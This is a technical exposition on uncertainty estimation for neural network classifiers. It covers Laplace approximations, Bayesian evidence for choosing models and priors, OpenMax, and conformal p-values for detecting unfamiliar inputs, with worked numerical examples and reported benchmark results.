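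With more than two classes, the default method multiplies each logit by a κ computed from that logit's own variance, then applies the softmax. This can change the predicted class, so the guarantee of unchanged accuracy holds only for two classes. If two logits are 3 and 2 with variances 16 and 0, for example, the scaled values are 1.11 and 2, and the second class wins. Such changes can improve accuracy. Kwok combined seven two-class classifiers to label patches of outdoor photographs, choosing the class with the highest output, and moderation lowered the error rate.

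### Linearising or sampling

The formula for s² assumes that the network responds linearly to changes in its weights. One can avoid this assumption by drawing weights from the Gaussian, running the network with each draw and averaging the probabilities. The software package *laplax* (2025) offers both options. Sampling often works worse than the linear formula, even though it uses the real network instead of a linear approximation.

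Suppose the logit for some training input is a = v·u, with trained weights v = u = 1. Moving to v = 3 and u = −1 leaves the logit unchanged to first order, because the gradient is (1, 1) and the step is (2, −2). This input therefore adds no curvature to the Gauss–Newton matrix in that direction. If no other data constrain the direction, the Gaussian's width along it depends only on the prior. With a wide prior, a sample could easily land on these weights. The linearised logit is still 1 there, but the real network's logit is −3, so the sampled network no longer fits its training data.

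*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) calls the resulting underfitting severe. It also gives the usual argument for the remedy, that the Gauss–Newton matrix already relies on a linear approximation of the network, so the predictions should use the same approximation. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) describes another remedy, by Miani and colleagues (2025), which builds the distribution only from directions in which the curvature is zero. Moving along these directions does not change the fit to the training data to first order.

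### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that an ordinary ReLU network's confidence usually approaches 1 as an input moves away from the data. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that, for two classes, putting a Gaussian over the weights generally makes the confidence approach a value below 1 instead, even if only the last layer is treated as uncertain.

Far from the origin, the logit a of a ReLU network and its gradient both grow in proportion to distance, so s does too. For large s, κa is approximately a/(0.63s), which approaches a constant because the distance cancels.

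For example, in the one-dimensional network from the start, the logit beyond x = 1 was 1 + 0.8(x − 1), and the plausible slopes ran from −0.2 to 1.8. If we treat the slope as a Gaussian with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5, this range covers two standard deviations on each side of the mean, and the logit's standard deviation is s = 0.5(x − 1).

| Input x | Plain probability | Moderated probability |
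|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.9997 | 0.94 |
| 100 | practically 1 | 0.93 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.93 |

Moderation keeps the confidence from approaching 100% here, but its limit infinitely far from the data is 93%, which is still much too high. With a standard deviation of 2, the limit would be 65%.

The theorem's upper limit for the last-layer version is

f(‖w*‖ / √(πλ/8)),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the weights' covariance, the variance in the best-determined direction. If the weight vector has length 2 and λ is 0.01, the argument of f is 32 and the limit differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁴. More training data makes λ smaller and the guarantee weaker still.

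Kristiadi and colleagues tested the methods on photographs and on noise images multiplied by 2,000, which put their pixel values far outside the valid range. The AUROCs in the table use the confidence after averaging over the weights as the score.

| Training data and foreign data | Ordinary network | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and scaled noise | 0.109 | 1.000 | 0.896 | 0.876 |
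| CIFAR-100 and scaled noise | 0.028 | 0.999 | 0.842 | 0.842 |
| MNIST and scaled noise | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.537 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 and house numbers | 0.788 | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.801 |
| MNIST and clothing | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.963 | 0.986 |

The improvement on scaled noise is usually very large, but the last-layer version failed on MNIST, where its average confidence on the noise was still 99.9%. The gains on real images were small. The last-layer version raised the AUROC by at most 0.016 for the pairs in the table, and by 0.028 for MNIST and EMNIST, a related set of handwritten characters. The all-layer versions sometimes lowered the AUROC.

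Tuning also contributed to the noise results. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance by rewarding low confidence on unscaled noise images as well as a good fit to held-out data. A larger prior variance lowers confidence on familiar inputs too. In a two-class version of CIFAR-10, it lowered average confidence from 98.9% to 50.6% on noise images scaled up by a factor of 100, and from 96.3% to 76.4% on familiar images. The predicted classes did not change, so much of the drop on familiar images may be unwarranted.

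Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) addressed the remaining overconfidence in a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They observe that the logit grows linearly with distance while its variance grows only with the square. To the logit they add a random function drawn from a Gaussian process with mean zero and variance that grows with the cube of the distance. The ratio of a to s then shrinks to zero, and all classes become equally likely in the limit, even when there are more than two.

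In the one-dimensional example, adding 0.01x³ to the variance leaves the probability at 0.84 for x = 2 but lowers it to 0.76 at x = 100 and 0.60 at x = 1,000. The added variance is close to zero near the origin, where the method assumes the data lie, so predictions for ordinary inputs barely change. The drawback is that the added uncertainty comes from an assumption about distance instead of from the labels. If the function were applied only to raw pixels, it would add little uncertainty for an unfamiliar photograph whose pixel values are as moderate as those of the training images. The paper therefore also applies it to the network's hidden features.

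### Better probabilities, similar rankings

On ordinary photographs, the Laplace approximation improves calibration more than detection. Daxberger and colleagues tested two last-layer versions on several foreign datasets: the default, and one with a full covariance built from the gradients of the training loss. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on foreign images was 76.1% for the ordinary network, 69.0% for the default version and 55.7% for the other. The corresponding AUROCs were 0.921, 0.922 and 0.924, so the ranking of foreign images against familiar ones hardly changed.

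The predicted probabilities improved more. On ordinary test images, the default version had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared and the same accuracy as the original network. The full-covariance version was best on corrupted images but slightly worse on clean ones. Daxberger and colleagues also tried five datasets with realistic changes, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from new regions. On these, the approximation was much better calibrated than the ordinary network and about as well calibrated as temperature scaling, an even simpler method.

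Later work has extended the method to larger models, but the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still considers the last-layer variants the most practical. *VOLTA* (2026) describes two attempts to scale up the linearised version, ELLA and VaLLA. ELLA works on Vision Transformers. VaLLA trains on random batches, so the computation it needs grows more slowly than the dataset, and it reportedly gives better predictions than last-layer and Kronecker-factored versions.

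*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) tested a variant of the Laplace approximation on ImageNet with small Vision Transformers. The variant reached an accuracy of 78.5% and an expected calibration error of 0.058. The paper's variant of SNGP had the same calibration error. A third method, HET, was better calibrated, with an error of 0.022, but slightly less accurate. Laplace error bars are thus feasible at this scale.

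Results on language models are weaker. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice grade-school science questions, then tested them on undergraduate chemistry and physics. Every method was worse calibrated on the harder questions, and the Laplace method in particular had poor accuracy on them. Because these questions have more than two possible answers, the approximation is not guaranteed to preserve the original predictions.

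### The assumptions and how to check them

The Gaussian describes one peak of the posterior. There are many others, but most are harmless. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their weights gives a different peak with exactly the same predictions. Other peaks are a problem when their predictions differ. Two networks that fit the training data equally well might disagree completely about an unfamiliar ape, and error bars around one of them may not reflect that disagreement. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes the approximation as a "pragmatic, local posterior estimate". Daxberger and colleagues say that relying on one peak may be less limiting in practice than it sounds. Training a few more networks from different starting points and comparing their predictions is a direct way to check for such disagreement.

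Linearity is easier to test. One can change the weights by about one standard deviation in a few random directions and compare the network's new logits with the linear prediction. Large differences mean that s² describes the linearised network but not the real one.

The expansion of M also assumes that training has reached a minimum. Suppose training stopped early at a weight where the slope of M is 5 and the curvature is 25. The quadratic approximation then has its minimum 5/25 = 0.2 away, which is one standard deviation. People commonly treat the weights of a downloaded network as the minimum, even when the network was trained with a different weight decay or none. The gradient of M at these weights shows how large the discrepancy is.

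The prior matters most where data are scarce, which is also where error bars are most useful. In the two-feature example with 100 training inputs, the probability at (0, 3) was 0.93 with a prior variance of 1. With the same trained weights, it is 0.90 for a prior variance of 10 and 0.97 for a variance of 0.1. People usually choose this variance using held-out data or by maximising the Bayesian evidence. If the scores change substantially within a reasonable range of priors, they reflect the choice of prior more than the data.

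It is hard to choose a reasonable prior for a ReLU network. Multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by 3 and dividing the weights out of it by 3 leaves every prediction unchanged. Pal and Rai (2026) show in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* that this rescaling can still change the error bars, because the prior gives every weight the same variance whatever its scale.

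Their simplest case is a network with one hidden unit that predicts a number, c · max(0, ax), with positive weights a and c. If the noise variance and the prior variance are 1 and the squares of the training inputs add up to 1, then at x = 1

s² = (a² + c²) / (1 + a² + c²).

This is 0.67 for a = c = 1 and 0.90 for a = 3 and c = 1/3, although the two networks compute the same function. Pal and Rai propose rescaling each hidden unit to a standard balance between its incoming and outgoing weights before fitting the Gaussian. They prove that networks related by such rescaling then get the same error bars, but someone still has to choose the standard balance.

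### Error bars do not measure density

Even if all these assumptions held, the method would still treat the list of classes as given. MacKay himself notes that such a classifier does not model the density of its inputs. It estimates only the probability of each class given the input.

Unusual inputs often have a large s², but they can also have a small one. In the two-feature example, s² is smallest at the midpoint (3, 0). If each class instead formed a tight cluster around its own mean, with no training inputs between the clusters, s² would still be smallest at the midpoint by symmetry, even though a density estimate there would be almost zero.

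## Bayesian evidence as a score for the model

The width of a Laplace error bar depends on the prior, and a common way to choose the prior is to maximise the *evidence*, also called the *marginal likelihood*. This is the probability that a model gives the training labels, averaged over its prior on the weights:

P(labels | model) = ∫ P(labels | w) p(w) dw.

The evidence scores how well a model and its prior together predict the training labels. It is one number for the whole training set, so it cannot be used to tell an unfamiliar photograph from a familiar one. It affects the prediction for a single input only when it is used to set the strength of the prior, which changes the width of the error bars, or to weight the predictions of several models.

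### Why flexibility lowers the evidence

Suppose ten training images each show a cat or a dog, and two models ignore the images. The first gives every label a probability of 0.5. The second has one weight, the probability of "cat", with a uniform prior between 0 and 1.

| Training labels | Evidence, fixed model | Evidence, flexible model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cats, 5 dogs | 1/1,024 | 1/2,772 | 2.7 to 1 for the fixed model |
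| 9 cats, 1 dog | 1/1,024 | 1/110 | 9.3 to 1 for the flexible model |

The flexible model with its weight at 0.5 fits the even split exactly as well as the fixed model. Its evidence is lower because most of its prior lies on other values of the weight, which fit these labels worse. When nine of the ten images show cats, the flexible model has the higher evidence because its better fit at some values outweighs the poor fit at others. The evidence therefore penalises unnecessary flexibility without a separate rule, a property known as the Bayesian Occam's razor.

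### Fit and penalty in the Laplace formula

For a neural network the integral has no exact solution, but the Laplace approximation gives an estimate. With trained weights w*, k weights in total, prior variance 1/α and curvature matrix A, it is

log evidence ≈ log P(labels | w*) − (α/2)‖w*‖² − ½ log det A + (k/2) log α.

The first term measures how well the trained network fits the labels. The second penalises weights far from zero, the prior mean. Along each eigenvector of A, the last two terms add up to the logarithm of the posterior width divided by the prior width. This sum is zero for a weight that the data leave undetermined, because the two widths are equal. If the data narrow a weight to a tenth of its prior width, the sum lowers the log evidence by log 10, or 2.3.

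In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay calls the product of the terms that multiply the best-fit likelihood the *Occam factor*. When the prior is uniform over a wide range, this factor is the ratio of the posterior width to the prior width, and its logarithm can be read as the amount of information the data provide about the weights.

Suppose an extra weight improves the fit by 3 log units, and its posterior width is 1/100 of its prior width. The narrowing subtracts log 100, or about 4.6, from the log evidence, which therefore falls by 1.6 overall, favouring the simpler model by about 5 to 1. This assumes that the fitted weight lies near the prior mean. If it lies two prior standard deviations away, the log evidence falls by another 2 log units and the odds rise to about 37 to 1.

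The result also depends on the prior width. If the prior is ten times wider, the odds for the simpler model rise to about 50 to 1. If it is ten times narrower, the odds become about 2 to 1 in favour of the model with the extra weight. The fit to the training data is nearly the same in all these cases.

### Setting the prior strength

A larger α narrows the prior, which lowers the cost of determining each weight but raises the penalty for large weights. To find the best balance, let c₁, c₂, … be the curvatures that come from the data alone, so that the eigenvalues of A are cᵢ + α. For fixed w* and cᵢ, the evidence is highest when

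α‖w*‖² = γ, where γ = Σᵢ cᵢ / (cᵢ + α).

Each term in γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the data, rather than the prior, determine the corresponding weight. MacKay therefore calls γ the effective number of parameters.

Suppose a network has three weights with data curvatures of 99, 9 and 0.1, and α starts at 1. Then γ is 0.99 + 0.90 + 0.09 = 1.98, so the data determine about two of the three weights. If ‖w*‖² is 0.5, the next estimate of α is 1.98/0.5, or about 4.

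| Data curvature | Posterior variance at α = 1 | Posterior variance at α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.010 | 0.0097 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.077 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.24 |

We then retrain with the new α and repeat the calculation until α converges. For an input whose logit depends only on the third weight, this step reduces the logit's variance to about a quarter of its previous value. The data provide almost no information about that weight. Its error bar shrinks because it shares a prior with the other two weights, which turned out to be small. The smaller variance may be wrong if the third weight belongs to a different layer with a different natural scale.

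Maximising the evidence also gives only a single best value of α, as *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026) points out. The error bars therefore don't include any remaining uncertainty about α.

### Weighting several models

The evidence can also combine models. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each model is proportional to its evidence times its prior probability, and the combined prediction is

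P(class | x, data) = Σᵢ P(model i | data) P(class | x, model i, data).

If two models are equally likely beforehand and one has five times the evidence of the other, their weights are 0.83 and 0.17. If they give a class probabilities of 0.95 and 0.40 for some input, the combined probability is 0.86. The weights are the same for every input, but combining the models reduces confidence only where they disagree.

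*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that people commonly skip the weighting and keep the model with the highest evidence. For deep networks, weighting and selection usually give the same answer. The log evidence is a sum over all training examples, so an average difference of 0.01 per image adds up to 500 over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The second model then gets a weight of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, so the combined prediction doesn't reflect any disagreement between the two. Such a weight would be justified only if the estimates were accurate to within a few log units and one of the models were correct.

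### MacKay's comparison with test error

High evidence does not guarantee good predictions on new data, so MacKay tested whether the two were correlated. He trained a hundred networks of varying complexity to interpolate noisy data. Log evidence correlated very strongly with test error, whereas the networks that fitted the training data best did not have the lowest test error. The correlation became much poorer when he gave all weights the same decay rate, which amounts to a single shared prior. He acknowledged that nobody had yet established a theoretical link between evidence and performance on new data.

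MacKay applied the same framework to classification networks in a 1992 paper. He reports that he successfully used it to choose the strength of the weight decay, and he also used it to rank solutions with different numbers of hidden units.

### Computing the evidence for deep networks

*Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) made the calculation practical for larger networks. The main obstacle is the determinant of A, a matrix with one row and one column per weight. With a Kronecker-factored approximation, one can compute each layer's determinant from just the eigenvalues of two much smaller matrices. One multiplies every eigenvalue of the first by every eigenvalue of the second, adds the prior strength to each product, and multiplies the results. A diagonal approximation takes even less computation, because the determinant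 is the product of the diagonal entries.

Their method uses the evidence both during and after training. In the image experiments, they paused training every ten passes through the data, estimated the evidence, and took 100 gradient steps to adjust each layer's prior strength. After training, they compared the final evidence of different architectures. Training with the Kronecker-factored version took about twice as long as an ordinary run, which would have given cross-validation time to try only two settings.

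The table compares the test accuracy with that of networks whose settings came from cross-validation or an earlier paper.

| Dataset and network | Baseline | Evidence, Kronecker-factored | Evidence, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 88.1% | 89.8% | 85.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 91.4% | 92.1% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.4% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 83.7% | 86.1% | 85.8% |

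The Kronecker-factored version beat the baseline in all four cases. The diagonal version did nearly as well on three networks but lost accuracy on the fully connected one. With data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), the baseline ResNet matched the accuracy of the ResNet trained using the evidence, but the latter was still better calibrated and better at detecting house numbers. This improvement came from training with different weight decay, since the evidence was never used to score the house numbers.

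Immer and colleagues also ranked about 40 networks per dataset by evidence. The rank correlation with test accuracy was 0.97 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST, where the evidence was often highest for much smaller networks that were slightly less accurate. Their method matched or beat cross-validation on six of eight small regression datasets. On one of the other two, a set of yacht measurements, the version with the full curvature matrix had an average test loss of 5.89, compared with 1.01 for a Laplace approximation tuned by cross-validation.

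### Predicting with the prior

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, dispute that the evidence is the right quantity for choosing a classifier. They accept it for comparing fixed hypotheses, such as rival explanations of Mercury's orbit. But the evidence measures how well the prior predicts the training data, while someone choosing a classifier wants to know how well the trained model will predict new data.

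The difference is easiest to see when a model predicts the training labels one at a time, updating after each one. The evidence is the product of the probabilities it gives to the actual labels. Suppose the nine cats in the earlier example come before the dog. The flexible model gives the first cat a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4, and so on up to 9/10 for the ninth, then gives the dog 1/11. The product is 1/110, as in the table. The early predictions count as much as the later ones, even though they are based on almost no data.

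A version of one of their examples shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 100 measurements from a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance 1 have an average of 1. The prior for the unknown mean is a Gaussian centred at 0.

| Prior standard deviation | Estimated mean after 100 measurements | Relative evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1/61 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000 | 1/606,000 |

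All three models make practically the same predictions after training. The wide priors lose because they made the first measurement look extremely unlikely.

The evidence can also be higher for the worse model. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies and fitted one model with nine frequencies and another with three. The nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better, but its log evidence was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the three-frequency model. Weighting the models by their evidence would give the worse one more than 60 billion times the weight of the better one. Over many orderings of the data, the nine-frequency model predicted the next point better once it had been fitted to about 50 points, but its evidence remained lower until there were 297 points.

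The prior caused the problem because it gave high and low frequencies equally large coefficients, whereas the true coefficients shrank with frequency. With a prior that matched this decline, the nine-frequency model did well on both small and large datasets. Lotfi and colleagues show that choosing the prior by its evidence can also overfit. A prior concentrated on one overfitted solution has very high evidence, since it predicts the training labels almost perfectly. When they used a neural network as the mean of a Gaussian process and trained that network by maximising the evidence, the resulting model was overconfident outside the training data.

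High evidence is a poor guide to a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Two models can have the same evidence even if, far from the training data, predictions vary across plausible weights in one model but not in the other.

### Why the results on deep networks differ

Lotfi and colleagues also repeated the architecture comparison on 25 convolutional and residual networks, using a set-up similar to that of Immer and colleagues. When they fixed the prior strength at α = 100, networks with higher evidence tended to have higher test accuracy. The correlation became increasingly negative at α = 0.1 and α = 0.001, although α had little effect on accuracy.

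The Laplace formula explains part of this. Lowering α from 100 to 0.001 makes the prior 316 times wider, which adds about 5.8 to the penalty for each weight that the data determine well. Larger networks tend to have more such weights, so their evidence falls further.

When Lotfi and colleagues chose α by maximising the evidence, the correlation became positive again, and it was stronger with a separate α for each layer. With one shared α, it stayed negative among the convolutional networks. Immer and colleagues used a separate α for each layer, so the two sets of results are largely compatible. MacKay's correlation had also weakened when all weights shared one decay rate. The evidence seems to rank networks well only when the prior is flexible enough, and there is no general rule for how flexible it must be.

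The Laplace approximation adds its own error because it covers only one peak of the posterior. For example, a network with eight hidden units in one layer has 8! = 40,320 equivalent peaks that differ only in the order of the units. If the peaks don't overlap, an estimate based on one of them understates the log evidence by 10.6. This error depends on the number of units. Better approximations would not answer the main objection, however, because Lotfi and colleagues computed the evidence exactly in the examples with measurements and waves.

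### Conditional evidence and held-out data

Lotfi and colleagues propose leaving out the early predictions. Their *conditional marginal likelihood* is

log P(yₘ, …, yₙ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁),

the log probability of the later labels after the model has learned from the first m − 1. In the example with 100 measurements, suppose the first 20 also average 1. After conditioning on them, the models with prior standard deviations of 1 and 100 differ by less than 0.1% in the probability they give the other 80. In the wave example, the conditional version correctly favoured nine frequencies. For the deep networks, it correlated positively with accuracy at both high and low prior strengths, except that the largest convolutional networks were outliers. These were poorly calibrated, and temperature scaling improved the correlation. The conditional version can still overfit, because maximising it fits the model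 to the later labels.

*On Bayesian Model Selection*, Andreas Kirsch's reply in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that this quantity is closely related to cross-validation. Unlike in an ordinary validation loss, the model learns from each held-back label before predicting the next. Kirsch therefore considers the quantity suitable for systems that continue to learn, and validation loss more suitable for a model that will stay fixed. In his test, a linear regression with 64 features, the evidence failed to identify the best of three models. The conditional version identified it only after the models had been given four-fifths of the data.

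Kirsch also found that the first version of the deep-network experiment had mistakenly computed a validation loss. Lotfi and colleagues corrected it and replied that the mistake affected one panel of one figure, that the corrected result was qualitatively the same, and that they had never proposed the conditional evidence as a replacement for cross-validation. They reported that the conditional evidence predicted accuracy better than validation loss did, but according to Kirsch, this holds only for the validation loss of a single trained network. When the network's predictions were averaged over the posterior before computing the loss, the loss correlated better with accuracy than the conditional evidence did.

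Validation loss is therefore the simpler choice for someone who has held-out data and wants a fixed classifier. Evidence is more useful when labelled data are too scarce to hold any back, or when there are too many settings to try one by one. Maximising the evidence is still a common way to choose a model's settings, according to *laplax*.

### The same network with different evidence

Pal and Rai identify another problem with the Laplace formula. Rescaling the weights into and out of a ReLU unit can change both ‖w*‖² and the determinant of A without changing any prediction. The earlier network with one hidden unit, c · max(0, ax), computes the same function with a = c = 1 as with a = 3 and c = 1/3. But the evidence is highest at α = 0.41 for the first pair of weights and at α = 0.11 for the second, so the two networks end up with different priors.

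To measure the effect on a larger network, Pal and Rai trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST and made 20 randomly rescaled copies with identical logits. The value of α that maximised the evidence varied by a factor of 4.1, and the log evidence varied by almost 35,000. When they averaged over the weights, the probability of the same class for the same image differed by up to 0.26 between copies.

Rescaling can also change which model has the higher evidence. Pal and Rai compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one with 64 units per layer and one with 128. After they rescaled both to a standard balance, the narrower network's log evidence was 12,400 higher. Mildly rescaling both networks never changed this order. When they rescaled the wider network mildly and the narrower one strongly, the wider network had the higher evidence in all 400 comparisons.

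Ordinary training may already leave a network close to balanced, so random rescaling is a harsher test. Pal and Rai found that rescaling to the standard balance did not improve the predictions of ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. For a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it lowered the expected calibration error from 0.248 to 0.130 with almost no change in accuracy. But after rescaling, the network's average confidence was 64%, well below its accuracy of 77%. Rescaling to the standard balance makes the evidence independent of arbitrary scaling, but it does not address the objection that evidence measures the prior's predictions.

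### A different meaning of "evidence"

*Evidential deep learning* uses the same word for something else. In these methods, the network outputs a non-negative number eₖ for each of K classes and treats it as an imaginary count of observations supporting that class. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. The average probability of class k and the usual uncertainty score are

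pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / (e₁ + … + e_K + K) and u = K / (e₁ + … + e_K + K).

With three classes and outputs of 7, 0 and 0, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and u is 0.3. If all the outputs are zero, the probabilities are equal and u is 1.

The network computes these counts for a single input, without averaging over a prior on the weights, whereas the marginal likelihood scores a model on its whole training set. The counts also aren't numbers of real training examples. A network can output a large eₖ for an unfamiliar input, just as it can output a large logit, and if that input has the same features as a familiar one, the two inputs get the same counts.

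## Turning a score into a probability or an error rate

A user cannot decide from a squared distance of 36 alone whether to trust a prediction or call an expert. This score was very high in the two-feature example, but it would be very low in a network with 512 features, where familiar inputs average about 512. A log density of −900 is also hard to interpret, because it depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying all 512 features by 10 lowers every log density by 1,179, so the same input could just as well have scored −2,079.

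A user who wants to know how often familiar inputs score this high can estimate it from familiar data alone. Estimating how likely the prediction is to be wrong requires labelled examples. The probability that the input is novel also depends on how common novel inputs are.

### Tail probabilities from a Gaussian fit

If the features of a class follow the fitted Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distances of its members follow a *chi-squared* distribution. This is the distribution of a sum of squares of independent standard Gaussian variables, with one variable per feature. One can then compute a tail probability, the chance that a familiar input lies at least this far from its class mean. With two features, the formula is

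P(d² ≥ t) = exp(−t/2).

A squared distance of 2.25 has a tail probability of 0.32, and one of 36 has a probability of about 1.5 in 100 million. The score uses the nearest class mean, so it can't exceed the distance to the mean of the input's own class. If the fit is right, the real false-alarm rate is therefore no higher than the tail probability.

A density score without such a formula needs a simulation, which involves drawing many samples from the fitted model and counting how many have a density as low as the new input's.

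The small probabilities depend almost entirely on the shape of the Gaussian far from its centre, where there is little or no data to check it. The table compares the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed Student's t distribution that has five degrees of freedom and the same mean and covariance.

| Squared distance | Gaussian | Heavy-tailed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
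| 36 | 0.000000015 | 0.0016 |

The two distributions roughly agree at 2.25, but at 36 their probabilities differ by a factor of about 100,000. If a system processes 1,000 familiar images a day, a distance of 36 or more would occur on average once in 180 years under the Gaussian, and more than once a day under the alternative. This is a realistic concern because Müller and Hein found heavy tails in several networks.

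With many features, even a small error in the estimated variance can greatly change the false-alarm rate. For 512 features, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate under the Gaussian fit is a squared distance of 566. If the variance of new familiar images is 10% larger in every direction than the fitted variance, about 46% of them will exceed this threshold.

One can test the conversion on held-out familiar inputs. About 5% should have a tail probability below 0.05, and about 0.1% below 0.001. This test works for moderate probabilities, but nobody has enough held-out images to check a tail probability of 1.5 in 100 million.

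### Fitting only the largest distances

According to *extreme value theory*, the largest values in a sample tend towards one of a few families of distribution under fairly general conditions, much as averages of many measurements tend towards a Gaussian. One can therefore fit a distribution from one of these families to the largest training distances without modelling the rest.

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, used this idea in OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax with an extra "unknown" class. For each known class, OpenMax averages the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. It then measures how far each of these images lies from the average and fits a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances:

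F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ).

Here τ, λ and κ set the position, scale and shape of the curve. F(d) rises from 0 to 1 as d increases through the range of the largest training distances.

F(d) measures how unusual an input is for the class, not the probability that it is novel. If a class has 1,000 correctly classified training images, F(d) = 0.5 means that the input is farther out than about 990 of them, including about half of the 20 most distant. The probability that it is novel also depends on how common novel inputs are.

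OpenMax uses F to move part of each high logit to the unknown class. It takes the m highest logits and multiplies the i-th highest by

ωᵢ = 1 − ((m − i)/m) F(dᵢ),

where dᵢ is the distance to that class's average. The amounts removed add up to the logit of the unknown class, and a softmax over all the logits gives the final probabilities. (The algorithm printed in the paper has the exponential in place of F, which would shrink the logits of familiar inputs instead. The paper's text describes the version given here.)

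The earlier photograph of an airplane had logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, and the softmax gave cat a probability of 0.844. If m is 3 and F is 0.95 for cat and 0.99 for dog, the cat logit falls from 3 to 1.10 and the dog logit from 1 to 0.67. The amounts removed add up to the logit of the unknown class, 1.90 + 0.33 = 2.23. The unknown class then has a probability of 0.61, and the probability of cat falls to 0.20.

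OpenMax's outputs are not reliable probabilities, even though they add up to one. Adding 10 to every logit of every image changes neither the softmax nor the Euclidean distances, but would raise the probability of the unknown class from 0.61 to 0.86. Anyone who wants an error rate from OpenMax still has to measure it on held-out data.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, using 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 showed known classes and 15,000 showed classes missing from the training set. The other 15,000 were "fooling" images, artificial patterns that people cannot recognise but the network labels with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the softmax with its best rejection threshold, and was particularly good at rejecting the fooling images.

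OpenMax had more trouble with unknown classes that resemble known ones. A new species of shark, for example, can produce logits close to the average for a known shark. OpenMax therefore also rejects any input whose highest probability is below a threshold. Fitting the Weibull distribution to more than 20 distances made OpenMax reject more unknown images, but also more known ones.

A later method, MetaMax, fits Weibull distributions directly to the logits and does not need class averages or distances. Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) report that it outperforms OpenMax.

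### Conformal p-values

A more direct way to find out how often familiar inputs score this high is to count. One sets aside n familiar inputs, the *calibration set*, which played no part in training the network or fitting the score. The *conformal p-value* of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

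The formula needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the new input is familiar, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 scores, so the chance that it is one of the five highest is 5/1,000. Flagging every input with p ≤ 0.005 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. Without it, an input that scored higher than the whole calibration set would get a p-value of zero. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so 999 calibration inputs cannot support a probability as small as 1.5 in 100 million.

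The argument requires the new input and the calibration inputs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. Calibrating on training images violates it, and so does calibrating on pictures from one camera and using the detector on pictures from another, even if the classifier works equally well on both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives three options when conditions change, which are collecting calibration data from the new setting, modeling the change, or accepting that the guarantee no longer applies.

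The guarantee is also only an average over possible calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that a user who has only one calibration set may be unlucky. When the scores have no ties, the real false-alarm rate at threshold t follows a known distribution,

Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)t rounded down.

With t = 0.05, the rate averages 5% for both 99 and 999 calibration inputs, but its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points with 99 and 0.7 with 999. Stricter thresholds (smaller t) need more calibration inputs, because the standard deviation divided by the mean is roughly proportional to 1/√(nt), where n is the number of calibration inputs.

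Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this on about 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They made 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images and measured the false-alarm rate for each set on the remaining images. The rates varied almost exactly as the formula predicts.

Bates and colleagues also derive larger p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, this correction raises a p-value from 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The detector therefore catches fewer novel inputs.

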